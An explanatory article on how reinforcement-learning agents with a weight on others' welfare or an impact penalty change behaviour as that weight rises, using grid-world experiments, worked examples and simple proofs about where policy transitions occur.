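# How an AI agent's behaviour changes as it gives more weight to the welfare of others

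## What is a caring weight, and what does it multiply?

A caring weight is a number in an AI agent's objective that sets how much the welfare of others counts relative to the agent's own task. At zero, the agent considers only its task. As the number rises, the agent gives up more of its own reward for the sake of others. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It addresses the problem that people leave out most of what they care about when they write down a goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that later papers repeat. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path, because the vase is not part of its goal.

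A related family of methods leaves welfare out and instead subtracts a penalty for changing the world, whoever the change affects. The penalty weight, λ, multiplies this penalty. For both the caring weight and λ, a designer wants to know at which values the agent starts to behave differently, and whether there is a useful range, meaning values at which the agent can finish its job without causing harm.

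### A robot in a shared kitchen

*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a robot chef in a student dormitory kitchen. The chef is the *agent*, the system that chooses actions. After each action it receives a *reward*, a number that the designer's formula assigns to what just happened. Suppose the reward is −1 for every step, so that quick cooking scores best. A *policy* is a rule for what the chef does in each situation, and the *return* of a policy is the sum of rewards the chef expects from following it. Many settings add a *discount factor* γ, a number up to 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 0.35 times as much as the same reward now. With γ = 1, later rewards count in full, and a meal that takes 12 steps has a return of −12.

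*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated kitchen where students cook after the agent, a chef. The students are *bystanders*, meaning that the chef's actions affect them but its task does not include their rewards. Closing the fridge takes the chef one extra step, which lowers its return by one point. If it leaves the door open, the food spoils and the next cook cannot finish. A chef that maximises its own return therefore leaves the door open.

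This set-up simplifies the problem considerably. The students arrive only after the chef has finished, and they follow fixed policies, so they never learn to take advantage of a considerate chef. The chef doesn't need to know who is coming. It uses a list of possible *value functions*, each giving the return that some student could expect from a given state of the kitchen, and a probability for each function.

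### One objective on three scales

The chef with a caring weight maximises

own return + α × others' return.

The weight α sets the most the chef will give up for each point that someone else gains. At α = 0.25, that is a quarter of a point. When α is above 1, the chef will accept a loss larger than the other's gain, which is self-sacrifice in the strict sense.

Researchers write the same trade-off in several ways. Alamdari and colleagues put one "caring coefficient" on the agent's own reward and another on the others' return. Multiplying both coefficients by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies, so only their ratio matters, and α is the coefficient on the others' return divided by the coefficient on the agent's own reward. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) uses the same two-weight sum to describe most forms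 of *social value orientation*, the psychologists' term for how much a person values other people's outcomes relative to their own.

Other authors make the two weights add up to 1. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, blend the two sides as (1 − s) × own + s × other's, where s is the weight on the other divided by the sum of both weights. This is the caring share, s = α/(1 + α). (They call it λ, though it has nothing to do with a penalty.)

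Psychologists prefer to express the weight as an angle θ, and so do some engineers. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) gives a car the objective cos θ × own + sin θ × other's, where the other is a pedestrian. Dividing by cos θ gives own + tan θ × other's, so α = tan θ. Panizza, Vostroknutov and Coricelli (2021), in *How conformity can lead to polarised social behaviour*, use tan θ directly in their model of how people divide money. At 30°, a point for the other person is worth about 0.58 of a point for oneself.

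| Caring weight α | Caring share s | Angle θ | Own return : others' return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0° | 1 : 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 14.0° | 4 : 1 |
| 2/3 | 0.4 | 33.7° | 3 : 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 45° | 1 : 1 |
| ∞ | 1 | 90° | 0 : 1 |

*Social Value Induction and Cooperation in the Centipede Game* labels the top row individualistic, the row for α = 1 cooperative and the bottom row altruistic. It also describes a competitive type, who maximises their own payoff minus the other player's. This corresponds to α = −1, where another's loss counts as a gain.

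The scales space their values very differently. Everything from α = 1 to infinity fits into the upper half of the share scale, so raising s from 0.8 in steps of 0.1 takes α from 4 to 9 and then to infinity. The bottom row, s = 1, is a special case because the agent's own return no longer counts, which leaves the agent no reason to do its task. With any finite α, however large, the agent still uses its own return to choose between two policies that are equally good for others.

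Conversion between the scales is exact for an agent that always picks the best policy. It is slightly off for an agent that chooses with some randomness and favours better options more strongly as the gap between options widens, because larger weights widen that gap. Equal weighting, for example, means weights of 1 and 1 on the first scale, 0.5 and 0.5 on the second, and about 0.71 and 0.71 on the third. In simulations by Albarracin and colleagues, multiplying both weights by a constant gave exactly the same runs as multiplying the precision of the agent's choices by that constant.

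Comparisons between papers can mislead because some formulas add up the welfare of others and some average it. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) gives each named agent a weight and adds up the results. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) averages over the other agents. With five others, an α of 1 on the average gives each of them a weight of only 0.2.

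The other detail is that one of the two training methods Mohamed and colleagues test counts the agent's own score twice, once by itself and again inside the angle term. If that term has strength 1, an angle of 45° gives the agent's own score a weight of 1.71 and others' scores a weight of 0.71. The caring weight is then about 0.41, not the 1 that the angle suggests. Even at 90°, it is only 1.

### What the weight multiplies

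So far "others' return" has stood for whatever follows the multiplication sign. The literature puts at least three different quantities there. In the formulas below, V(s) is the return that a student can expect from a kitchen in state s, s₀ is the kitchen as the chef found it and s′ the kitchen as the chef leaves it. (These are states, not caring shares.)

**Expected future return.** The chef finishes, and the formula adds

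α × Σ P(V) · V(s′),

the students' return averaged over the possible value functions, each with its probability P(V). Suppose the next student can expect −20 from the kitchen as the chef found it, −50 if the food has spoiled and −18 if the oven is already hot. Spoiling the food costs the chef 30α, and leaving the oven hot earns it 2α. The term therefore rewards help as well as restraint. Alamdari and colleagues also try a variant that replaces the average with the worst case on the list.

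**Losses against the starting state.** Here the formula adds

α × Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)).

The smaller of the two values counts, so spoiled food still brings a penalty of 30α relative to the kitchen as it was, but the hot oven no longer brings a bonus. Alamdari and colleagues noted in 2021 that the best policy may still do damage and then just enough good to cancel it. For example, a chef that finishes the milk and preheats the oven gets no penalty if the student ends up no worse off overall.

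**Deviation from doing nothing.** At every step the formula changes the chef's reward to

own reward − λ × d(actual state, no-op state).

The no-op is the action of doing nothing, and the no-op state is the kitchen that would have resulted. The function d measures the distance between the actual state of the kitchen and the no-op state. Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent penalised for any distance from the initial state will resist every source of change, including other people. If a student drinks the last of the milk while the chef is at work, the milk would have gone anyway, so its absence adds nothing to the distance from the no-op state.

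*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a general form of d that adds up differences in value between the two states. A designer can make d count only decreases or every change. If d counts every change in the student's prospects, the chef is penalised 2λ for the hot oven. The same favour therefore gives the chef 2α under the first formula, nothing under the second and a penalty under the third.

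In general, λ can't be converted to α. The published measures of d mostly track what the agent could still reach or achieve, which may differ from what matters to anyone else. The penalty may also be applied repeatedly. If the no-op comparison runs from the start of the episode, the agent is penalized 20 times for a change that lasts 20 steps, whereas the students' return is counted once, at the end. The two weights match only if d counts nothing but the others' losses, in units of their return, the penalty is applied once, and the world would have stayed as it was without the agent.

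At low weights the three formulas can be hard to tell apart, since all of them can get the fridge closed, but their effects diverge as the weight grows. One way to see why is to set the task reward to zero and check which policy the extra term favours by itself, as *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* does (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). A very high weight comes close to that situation.

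If the caring term uses expected future return, the chef serves the students for as long as it can help them. If the term counts only losses, all policies that leave nobody worse off tie for best, so the chef chooses among them by its own return and still makes dinner, provided it can do so harmlessly. If the term measures deviation, doing nothing gets the best possible score, zero, so the chef freezes if every useful action changes something. Even a moderate weight can make the agent behave differently under each formula. In one of the Toronto group's small grid worlds, an agent with a weight of 10 left a doll in a different place under each version of the caring term.

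### Why a weight has units

A *transition* here is a weight at which the best policy changes. (Reinforcement learning papers also use the word for a step from one state to the next.) In the fridge example, the chef's return is −12 and the student's is −50 with the door open; with it closed, they are −13 and −20. Closing the door lowers the chef's return by 1 and raises the student's by 30, so the two policies tie at α = 1/30, about 0.033, and the chef closes the door at any weight above that.

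If the designer deducts 10 points a step from the chef instead of 1, the chef loses 10 points by closing the door, and the transition rises to 10/30, about 0.33, even though nothing in the kitchen has changed. In general, multiplying the task reward by c multiplies every transition by c, for both λ and α. Multiplying the others' rewards by c divides the transitions in α by c. The caring share also changes, but not in proportion. In this example it rises from 0.03 to 0.25.

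A transition at α = 1 therefore means nothing unless we know what a point is worth on each side. This is rarely a problem in simulations where every agent loses 1 point per step, as in many studies, but elsewhere it is serious. Alamdari and colleagues list it among the limits of their method, since different agents may gain rewards on very different scales, and they concede that suitable corrections may be hard to find. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) makes the corresponding point about λ, which in general has to convert units of impact into units of reward as well as set their relative importance. Even a normalised penalty still depends partly on the task's units. For example, in attainable utility preservation, a method from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), the goal is worth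 exactly 1 and the agent stops reaching it once λ exceeds 1.

### From side effects to other people

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed side effects among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. They proposed penalising changes to the environment, but added that such penalties are a stand-in for what people really want, which is for an agent not to harm the interests of others. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015), a manuscript that later papers date to 2017, subtracts a multiple of the agent's impact from its goal and measures that impact against a world in which nobody had switched the agent on. Between 2018 and 2020, Krakovna and colleagues and Turner and colleagues developed penalty formulas that an agent could learn from, all based on the agent's own future abilities. In 2021 and 2022, Alamdari and colleagues returned to the interests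 of others by putting their expected returns directly into the objective, with an explicit weight on each agent. They then raised the weight to see what the agent would do.

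## What does a considerate agent do as its weight rises?

Alamdari and colleagues ran their experiments in *grid worlds*, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time and can pick things up, carry them and put them down. In every experiment, one agent learns and the others follow fixed policies. The learning agent's own reward always has a weight of 1, so the coefficient they report for the others' return is already α, except in the mail room experiment described below, where the weight multiplies something other than a return.

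The agent learns by Q-learning. For every situation and action, it stores an estimate of the return it will get if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can. After each step, it replaces that estimate with the reward it just received plus the highest estimate for the situation it has reached. It can do this instead of averaging over many visits because nothing in these worlds happens by chance. In most of the experiments, it also acts at random about a fifth of the time, because otherwise it might never find out what happens when it puts a key back.

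The caring term is usually added only when the agent finishes. Over many runs, the agent's value estimates come to reflect that term at earlier choices too, such as which way to walk to the exit. The researchers usually trained the next agent beforehand on its own reward alone, froze its policy and gave the learning agent the resulting value function. They chose fixed policies because, they argue, an AI agent in many real settings can't compel people to cooperate consistently, so a considerate agent has to manage without their help.

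### Sharing one key

The main experiment takes place in Craft-World, a grid with a toolshed, a materials shop and a factory. Two agents enter through the same door, one after the other. Each needs wood, a hammer and the factory key to make a box, and neither can leave until it has made one. The only key can be put down in just two places, one near the entrance and one near the exit. An agent loses 1 point for every step it takes. The first agent can also carry a second load of wood and a second hammer to the factory for the second agent, but it loses a further 12 points if it leaves the extra wood there.

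Alamdari and colleagues trained the first agent at 700 values of the weight α, from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01. At α = 0, it walks out with the key, and the second agent can't make its box. Once α is above zero, it puts the key down on its way to the exit, which leaves it little or no worse off and greatly benefits the second agent. At higher weights, it leaves the key near the entrance, where the second agent will come in, and carries the extra materials to the factory.

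The average return of the two agents peaks at a middle weight and falls once the first agent starts hauling. Since the average falls, the first agent loses more by hauling than the second gains. The hauling is therefore self-sacrifice in the strict sense, and it must begin at a weight between 1 and 7. The exact weight depends a good deal on the 12-point charge, which the experimenters chose. With a smaller charge, the agent would start hauling at a lower weight, and with a small enough charge, hauling might even have raised the average.

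The researchers saw the same trend with the other versions of their caring term. As α rises, the learning agent's return stays level or falls, while the others' return stays level or rises.

They also ran a version with both agents in Craft-World at the same time. They removed the option of carrying extra materials, because two moving agents already multiply the number of situations to learn. The second agent follows a hand-written script. It takes the key if it is there, collects the hammer and the wood, makes its box, leaves the key near the exit and goes. If the learning agent has the key, the scripted agent collects the other two things and waits near the exit for the learning agent to return it. The learning agent receives α times the scripted agent's reward at every step, instead of a single reward at the end.

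| Caring weight α | What the learning agent does | Its own return | Scripted agent's return | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.011 | Makes its box and leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Makes its box, then returns the key | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other use the key first, and waits | −33 | −25 | −58 |

When the learning agent returns the key, it loses one point and the scripted agent gains 90, so the first transition comes at α = 1/90, or about 0.011. The transition comes this early mainly because the experimenters set a 100-point penalty for an agent that can't finish its box. If the penalty had been 20 points, the scripted agent would have gained only 10 from getting the key back, and the learning agent would have kept the key until α reached 0.1.

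When α passes 1, the learning agent swaps places in the queue with the other agent, giving up 8 points so that the other can gain 8. Their combined total stays at −58. This isn't quite self-sacrifice, since the loss only equals the gain, but an agent with a weight above 1 will let the other go first even though the pair gains nothing by it. No further policy appears at higher α, because the researchers had removed the hauling.

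The agent's policy changes at caring shares of about 0.011 and 0.5. Between those points, which span almost the whole lower half of the scale, the agent returns the key but doesn't stand aside. Alamdari and colleagues calculated both points by hand and trained the agent at three weights. The training runs support the three policies in the table, but not the exact points where one policy gives way to the next.

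### Several bystanders at once

With one bystander, only the agent itself can lose from a higher weight. The garden experiment adds a third party. Three agents want to get from the same starting point to the same exit, and each loses 1 point per step. One of them has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. In their 2024 retelling, Alamdari and colleagues named the gardener Alice and the third agent Bob. The learning agent goes first. Its weight on Bob's return stays at 1, and only its weight on Alice's return changes.

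The agent tramples the garden at a weight of 0 and walks around it at 1. At a weight of 10 (a caring share of 0.91), it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces Bob to walk around the garden too.

The fence leaves the three of them worse off in total. The agent can avoid harming Alice by taking the detour, so the fence only adds protection from Bob. If Bob would have walked through once, Alice gains 20 points, the agent loses 50 and Bob loses his extra steps. With those numbers, the agent would start building at a weight slightly above 2.5 (50 divided by 20, plus a small amount for Bob's steps). The researchers trained the agent only at weights of 0, 1 and 10, so the experiment shows only that the transition lies between 1 and 10.

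Bob's extra steps are easy to overlook, and I think they matter more than the fence.

With a weight of 10 on Alice and 1 on Bob, the agent will take up to 10 points from Bob to save Alice one point. A high weight on one bystander therefore puts both the other bystanders and the agent's own task at risk. *Being Considerate* suggests two remedies but tests neither. A designer could give the largest weights to the people with the lowest expected return, or use a voting method to combine the value functions of the people in a group. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) concerns a related harm, in which an assistant that helps one user reduces a bystander's influence over what happens next.

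In the mail room, the five bystanders all count equally but can't all enter the same rooms. The learning agent picks up a key, uses it to collect a package, and must then leave the key in one of three places. Each bystander is equally likely to need it next. Two of them can enter Room 1, four can enter Room 2, and all five can enter the common area. Room 1 is the closest and the common area is far away.

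| Weight | Where the agent leaves the key | Share of the others who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room 1 | 40% |
| 5 | Room 2 | 80% |
| 25 | Common area | 100% |

These weights look large because they are not on the common scale for caring weights. The formula adds the weight times the probability that the next agent can start its task, which is at most 1. Alamdari and colleagues describe the weight as a budget, meaning the number of points the agent is willing to lose so that the next agent can go ahead. At a weight of 25, raising the probability from 80% to 100% is worth 5 points, so the walk to the common area can have been at most five steps longer than the walk to Room 2. At a weight of 5, the same improvement is worth one point, and the agent doesn't make the longer walk.

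Converting the weights to caring weights requires knowing how many points an agent loses when it can't get its package, which the experiment doesn't set. If the loss were 100 points, as for the stranded agent in Craft-World, the three weights would correspond to caring weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.25, all well below equal weighting.

### The same weight on different terms

Two further experiments hold the weight still and change what it multiplies. In the first, six agents take turns to play with a doll. Each comes in at its own entry point, plays, and goes out the same way, at a cost of 1 point per step. The learning agent goes first and has a weight of 10. With no caring term it leaves with the doll. With a caring term, it puts the doll in a place that depends on the formula:

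- If the term is the average of the agents' expected returns, it leaves the doll as close as possible to most of them.
- If the term is the worst case, it leaves the doll where the furthest agent has the shortest walk.
- If the term counts only losses against the starting state, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make things worse for agent 6.

For comparison, the researchers added an agent, modelled on the work of Krakovna and colleagues, that considers only what it could do itself in future. It takes the doll to its own entry point, where the doll would be handy for a second visit.

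A weight of 10 on the average over this many agents gives each agent a weight of at most 2. Under the worst-case formula, the full 10 falls on whichever agent is worst off. The placements don't seem to depend on the size of the weight, though. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, an earlier workshop version of the study, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues used a weight of 5 and described the same placements.

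The other experiment is the shared kitchen, which has α = 1 and four scenarios. Salad is the fridge example from earlier. In Peanut, cooking contaminates the kitchen. Cleaning it takes one step, but the next cook has an allergy and needs it disinfected, which takes two. In Salt, a tall agent has to put the salt back on a shelf, and the next cook is short. In Cookies, the next cook needs a hot oven, which the agent can switch on although it doesn't need the oven itself.

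The table lists the agent's extra steps, then the next cook's. Extra steps are those beyond what each would have needed if they had started from the original kitchen and ignored everyone else.

| Scenario | No caring term | Agent considers its own future tasks | Agent considers the next cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, cannot cook | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, cannot cook | 1, cannot cook | 2, 0 |
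| Salt | 0, cannot cook | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

The middle column shows an agent that imagines itself as the next cook. It does well when the two are alike, so it closes the fridge and heats the oven. But the agent has no allergy, so it only cleans the kitchen, even if the next cook has one. It is also tall, so it may put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter cook can't reach it. Raising the weight wouldn't help in either case, because the term it multiplies doesn't include the next cook's allergy or height.

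The kitchen scenarios give only a rough idea of the weights at which the agent's behaviour changes. In Cookies, one step by the agent saves the next cook two, so the agent would heat the oven at any weight above 0.5. In the other scenarios, an inconsiderate agent leaves the next cook unable to finish. Each step loses 1 point, so a cook who can never finish loses points without limit, and almost any positive weight is enough for the agent to prevent this.

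### Limits of the experiments

The experiments all use very small worlds. Training the agent took about 14 seconds on one computer for the garden and about 9 seconds for the mail room. The researchers varied the weight in small steps only in the first Craft-World experiment; elsewhere they tried at most three values. They suggest testing considerate agents next in SafeLife, a more complicated environment that other researchers have used to test side-effect penalties.

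The first limitation the paper lists is that its formula assumes the agent finishes before anyone else arrives. This rarely happens in real life, although a household robot that cleans while the residents are out comes close. In some settings the formula also gives the agent a reason never to finish, because carrying on postpones the penalty for harming others. The paper also lists the mismatch of reward scales described earlier.

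The biggest simplification is probably that the agent knows what the others want. In most of the experiments it has the exact value function of the agent that comes next, and in the rest it has only a handful of possibilities to consider. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say they haven't addressed how to obtain realistic value functions, and that an agent with the wrong ones might do more damage by trying to help. They also warn that anyone who can set the weight could misuse it, either by making it negative so that the agent works against other people, or by setting different weights for different people and so building unfairness into the system. As a partial safeguard, they propose testing a finished policy in many simulated variations of its environment before using it.

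### Estimating what others want

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, try to avoid using the others' value functions. Their test is based on a Chinese story about Sima Guang, who as a boy smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. An agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal worth 1 point and loses 0.01 points per step. The grid contains vats, and in some versions one vat holds a person. The agent's reward has no term for the vats or the person.

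The agent learns from its own experience how much it could achieve from each position under many randomly generated reward functions. If it steps into a vat, it stays stuck until the episode ends, so it learns that being in a vat is bad for nearly any purpose. It then applies these estimates to the other person's position. The full objective has a caring term and a penalty term. The caring term rewards actions that improve the other person's position compared with doing nothing, and the penalty term discourages actions that reduce what the agent itself could still achieve.

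Tong and colleagues also trained agents with one term at a time, and in this environment the two agents failed in opposite situations. With the penalty alone, the agent rescued the trapped person in at most 0.3% of episodes, because a rescue means breaking a vat. With the caring term alone, it rescued the person almost every time, but in the simplest world with nobody to rescue it left fewer than 1% of the vats intact. With both terms, it rescued people in over 99% of episodes and left 99% of the vats intact in that same simplest world.

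They then varied the two weights between 1 and 20, mostly keeping them equal. At 1, the agent still smashed empty vats to reach its goal faster. Above that, its behaviour hardly changed in most environments. They take this as a sign of robustness, which seems fair for the range they tried. But the range starts too high to show where rescuing begins. The curves also track only vats and rescues, so they wouldn't reveal an agent that had stopped reaching its goal. The weights also can't be converted to the common scale, because the caring term multiplies an estimated change in value under invented reward functions, not a return that the trapped person actually receives.

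### When the others are learning too

The other large assumption is that the bystanders follow fixed policies. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) studies a task that resembles Craft-World, except that every agent learns. Two agents share a grid with one key and two locked doors. Each agent earns a small reward for opening its own door, and both earn a larger one if both doors open. An agent sees only the squares around it, so when it finds the key, it can't tell whether the other agent has already used the key and put it down.

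The agents in Malenfant and Richards's task have no caring weight, and in principle they don't need one. An agent loses nothing by dropping the key after use, and the shared reward gives even a selfish agent a reason to do it. Yet all nine learning algorithms tested in the basic task opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Several almost stopped dropping the key. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't fix this.

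Dropping the key helps the other agent only if that agent has learned to pick it up and use it, and early in training it hasn't. In Craft-World, the second agent reliably uses a returned key, so a weight barely above zero is enough there. When the other agent is still learning, the benefit that the weight multiplies may be too uncertain for the first agent to detect.

Malenfant and Richards partly solved the problem by giving each agent a record of its own last action, so that it could connect dropping the key with the later reward. With this record, agents trained with a simple policy-gradient method (which adjusts the policy directly towards actions that led to more reward) learned to share the key far more often than chance, though their success varied widely. A correction to the learning rule, which accounts for the effect of a changing policy on the shared reward, reduced this variation.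 The more elaborate algorithms they tested with the same record still failed.

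## Why does behaviour change in steps?

At every weight between α = 0.011 and α = 1, the learning agent in the simultaneous version of Craft-World makes its box and then returns the key. Just above 1, it switches abruptly to a different plan, even though the weight rises smoothly. A little algebra shows why the behaviour jumps and at which weights.

### A line for every policy

A policy brings the agent some return R and the others some return W. Neither number depends on α, which comes in only when the agent scores the policy:

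score = R + α × W.

On a graph with α along the bottom, this is a straight line that starts at R and has slope W. Every policy has its own line, and the agent follows whichever line is highest at its weight. The three Craft-World policies have these lines:

| Policy | Score | α = 0 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the key | −24 − 123α | **−24** | −30.2 | −85.5 | −270 |
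| Return the key | −25 − 33α | −25 | **−26.7** | **−41.5** | −91 |
| Let the other go first | −33 − 25α | −33 | −34.3 | −45.5 | **−83** |

All three lines slope downwards because the scripted agent loses points whatever the learning agent does. The line for keeping the key starts highest but falls fastest, so it ends up below the other two.

A transition comes where the two highest lines cross. Setting their scores equal gives

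α* = (what the switch costs the agent) / (what the others gain from it).

In Craft-World, this gives a threshold of 1/90 for returning the key and 8/8 = 1 for letting the other go first. The lines for keeping the key and letting the other go first also cross, at 9/98 (about 0.092), but the agent's behaviour doesn't change there because returning the key scores about 7 points more than either.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) draws the same graph with two weights that add up to 1, so the horizontal axis is the caring share. Each line runs from the agent's own return on the left edge to the others' return on the right. Taking the highest line at each point gives a graph made of straight pieces that bends upwards wherever one line crosses above another, and *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that this holds for any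 number of weighted rewards. The agent's best score therefore has no jumps. At a transition, the old and new plans score the same, even when their consequences for everyone involved are very different.

The rule also refines the estimate of slightly above 2.5 for the fence in the garden experiment. Only the weight on Alice, the gardener, changes there, so Alice's return is the slope, and the agent's return plus Bob's is the starting point. With 50 points for the fence, x for Bob's extra steps and 20 saved for Alice, the agent should start building at a weight of

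(50 + x) / 20.

Alamdari and colleagues don't give x, but their results set an upper limit on it. At a weight of 1, the agent already takes the detour to spare Alice 20 points, so the detour can't be more than 20 steps longer than the direct path. Bob walks between the same two points, so x is also at most 20. The transition therefore lies between weights of 2.5 and 3.5, or caring shares of 0.71 and 0.78.

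This estimate assumes that Bob is the only person who comes later, that he would cross the garden once, and that the total loss from building the fence is 50 points. More traffic would change it a lot. If ten people like Bob were coming and the detour took two extra steps, the fence would cause a total loss of 70 points and save Alice 200. The agent would then build it at a weight of 0.35.

### Why the trend never reverses

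As α rose in the Toronto experiments, the others' return never fell and the agent's own return never rose. This must be true for any agent that always finds the best policy.

Take a smaller weight α₁ and a larger weight α₂. Policy 1, with returns R₁ and W₁, is best at the smaller weight, and policy 2, with returns R₂ and W₂, is best at the larger one. Each policy must score at least as well as the other at its own weight:

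R₁ + α₁W₁ ≥ R₂ + α₁W₂

R₂ + α₂W₂ ≥ R₁ + α₂W₁

Adding the two inequalities cancels R₁ and R₂ and leaves

(α₂ − α₁)(W₂ − W₁) ≥ 0.

Since α₂ is larger than α₁, W₂ can't be smaller than W₁, so the others do at least as well at the larger weight. The first inequality rearranges to R₁ − R₂ ≥ α₁(W₂ − W₁). The right-hand side can't be negative, so the agent itself does no better at the larger weight.

This is an *exchange argument*, in which we evaluate each policy at the other's weight. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) states the result for any weighted sum of two objectives. *Regression Adjustment for Ratios of Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2026) uses the same two inequalities in statistics, where the weight multiplies a penalty on the size of a model's coefficients. The argument also applies to impact penalties. As λ rises,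 neither the total penalty the agent incurs nor its return from the task can rise.

The two inequalities also imply that, as the weight rises from α₁ to α₂, the agent gives up at least α₁ and at most α₂ of its own points for each point the others gain. The agent therefore starts with the ways of helping that take the least from it for each point others gain, which is why small courtesies come before sacrifices.

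The proof depends on three conditions, and real agents can break all of them.

This argument assumes that the agent finds the best policy at each weight. If training leaves it up to ε points short of the best score, the same addition shows only that the others' return can't fall by more than 2ε/(α₂ − α₁) when the weight rises from α₁ to α₂. Alamdari and colleagues raised the weight in steps of 0.01, so an agent half a point short of the best score could let the others' return fall by as much as 100 points from one weight to the next. Since the best policies always produce a clean trend, the trend they found is mostly evidence that Q-learning found the best policies in a small world.

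R and W must also depend only on the policy, not on the weight. This is true when the others follow fixed policies or react to the agent's behaviour in a fixed way. It can fail when everyone learns at once, because the others may then settle into different habits in different training runs, and the same policy can bring different returns.

Finally, the guarantee holds only if the score is a weighted sum, and it covers only the term that the weight multiplies. If α multiplies the return of whoever is worst off, that return can't fall as α rises, but the average return can. In the garden, raising the weight on Alice's return can't lower her return or raise the agent's and Bob's returns taken together, but Bob's own return can fall.

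### Compromises that no weight selects

A designer might expect to reach any reasonable balance between the agent and the others by adjusting α finely enough. Often that isn't possible. Suppose a robot chef has three ways to leave a kitchen:

| Plan | Chef's return | Student's return |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it dirty | −10 | −40 |
| Clear the counters | −16 | −28 |
| Clean everything | −20 | −10 |

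No weight leads the chef to clear only the counters, even though that is the obvious choice if dinner has to be ready within 17 steps. It does more for the student than leaving the mess, and cleaning everything takes too long. Clearing the counters loses the chef 6 points and gains the student 12, so it beats leaving the mess only above α = 0.5. Cleaning everything loses the chef another 4 points and gains the student another 18, so it beats clearing the counters from α = 0.22 upwards. At every weight, then, at least one of the other two plans is better than clearing the counters. The chef switches directly from leaving the mess to cleaning everything at α = 10/30, or about 0.33.

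The reason is easier to see on a graph of the two returns, with one point for each plan. On the straight line between the two extreme plans, the student's return is −22 where the chef's is −16. Clearing the counters also gives the chef −16 but gives the student −28, so its point is below the line. If it gave the student −20 instead, its point would be above the line, and the chef would choose it at weights between 0.3 and 0.4.

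In multi-objective reinforcement learning, which studies agents with several rewards, the *convex hull* is the set of policies that are best under some weighting of those rewards. The survey's example is a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a second site with another mineral, or a third with smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies two sets of clients. But if the amounts there are small enough, no pair of prices for the minerals will make it the best choice.

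Operations researchers encountered this problem in the 1960s. Everett's 1963 paper, *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, proposed handling a limit on a resource by putting a penalty on its use and adjusting the penalty until use matched the limit. Everett called the method fail-safe because any solution it finds is a true one, but it doesn't find a solution to every problem. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* showed that when every choice is yes or no, the method can find only solutions at the corners of the set of possibilities.

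Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, pointed out that choosing between policies at random can fill the gaps. If the chef tosses a coin each day to decide whether to leave the mess or clean everything, it averages −15 and the student averages −25, which is better for both than clearing the counters. In general, for any policy the weights skip, some mixture of policies on the hull does at least as well on average for both sides. According to *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the agent can reach any point between two neighbouring corners by randomising its choice in only one situation.

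But neither the chef nor the student experiences the average on any given day. On half the days the chef still takes 20 steps, and on the other half the student still finds a filthy kitchen. The survey makes a similar point about medicine, where it may be wrong to decide a patient's treatment by tossing a coin.

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) tested how much this matters in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and looks for food. Killing harmless creatures such as cows is an easy way to eat. One agent's game reward counted only while it had killed at most one such creature in the current episode. Another agent received a penalty for killing, which the training procedure adjusted to hold the average at half a killing per episode. The two agents earned almost the same return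 and killed at almost the same average rate, but the first killed more than once in 0.4% of episodes and the second in 1.3%.

That difference is small, but it was much larger in a second task, where the agents had to limit how much wood they cut. The agent with the limit built into its objective committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the agent whose objective included a weighted penalty for violations. A weighted sum gives the same total for three violations in one episode and none in the next two as for one violation in each, so no weight can express a limit that has to hold in every episode.

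### How many steps, and how far apart

An agent with a finite number of situations and actions has a finite number of policies, if we leave out those that use chance, so there are a finite number of lines and transitions. Most policies don't have the highest line at any weight, because they waste steps without helping anyone.

All returns in Craft-World are whole numbers, so each transition at a positive weight must lower the agent's return by at least 1 point. Its return falls from −24 to −33 over the whole range, which allows at most nine transitions, and the agent makes two.

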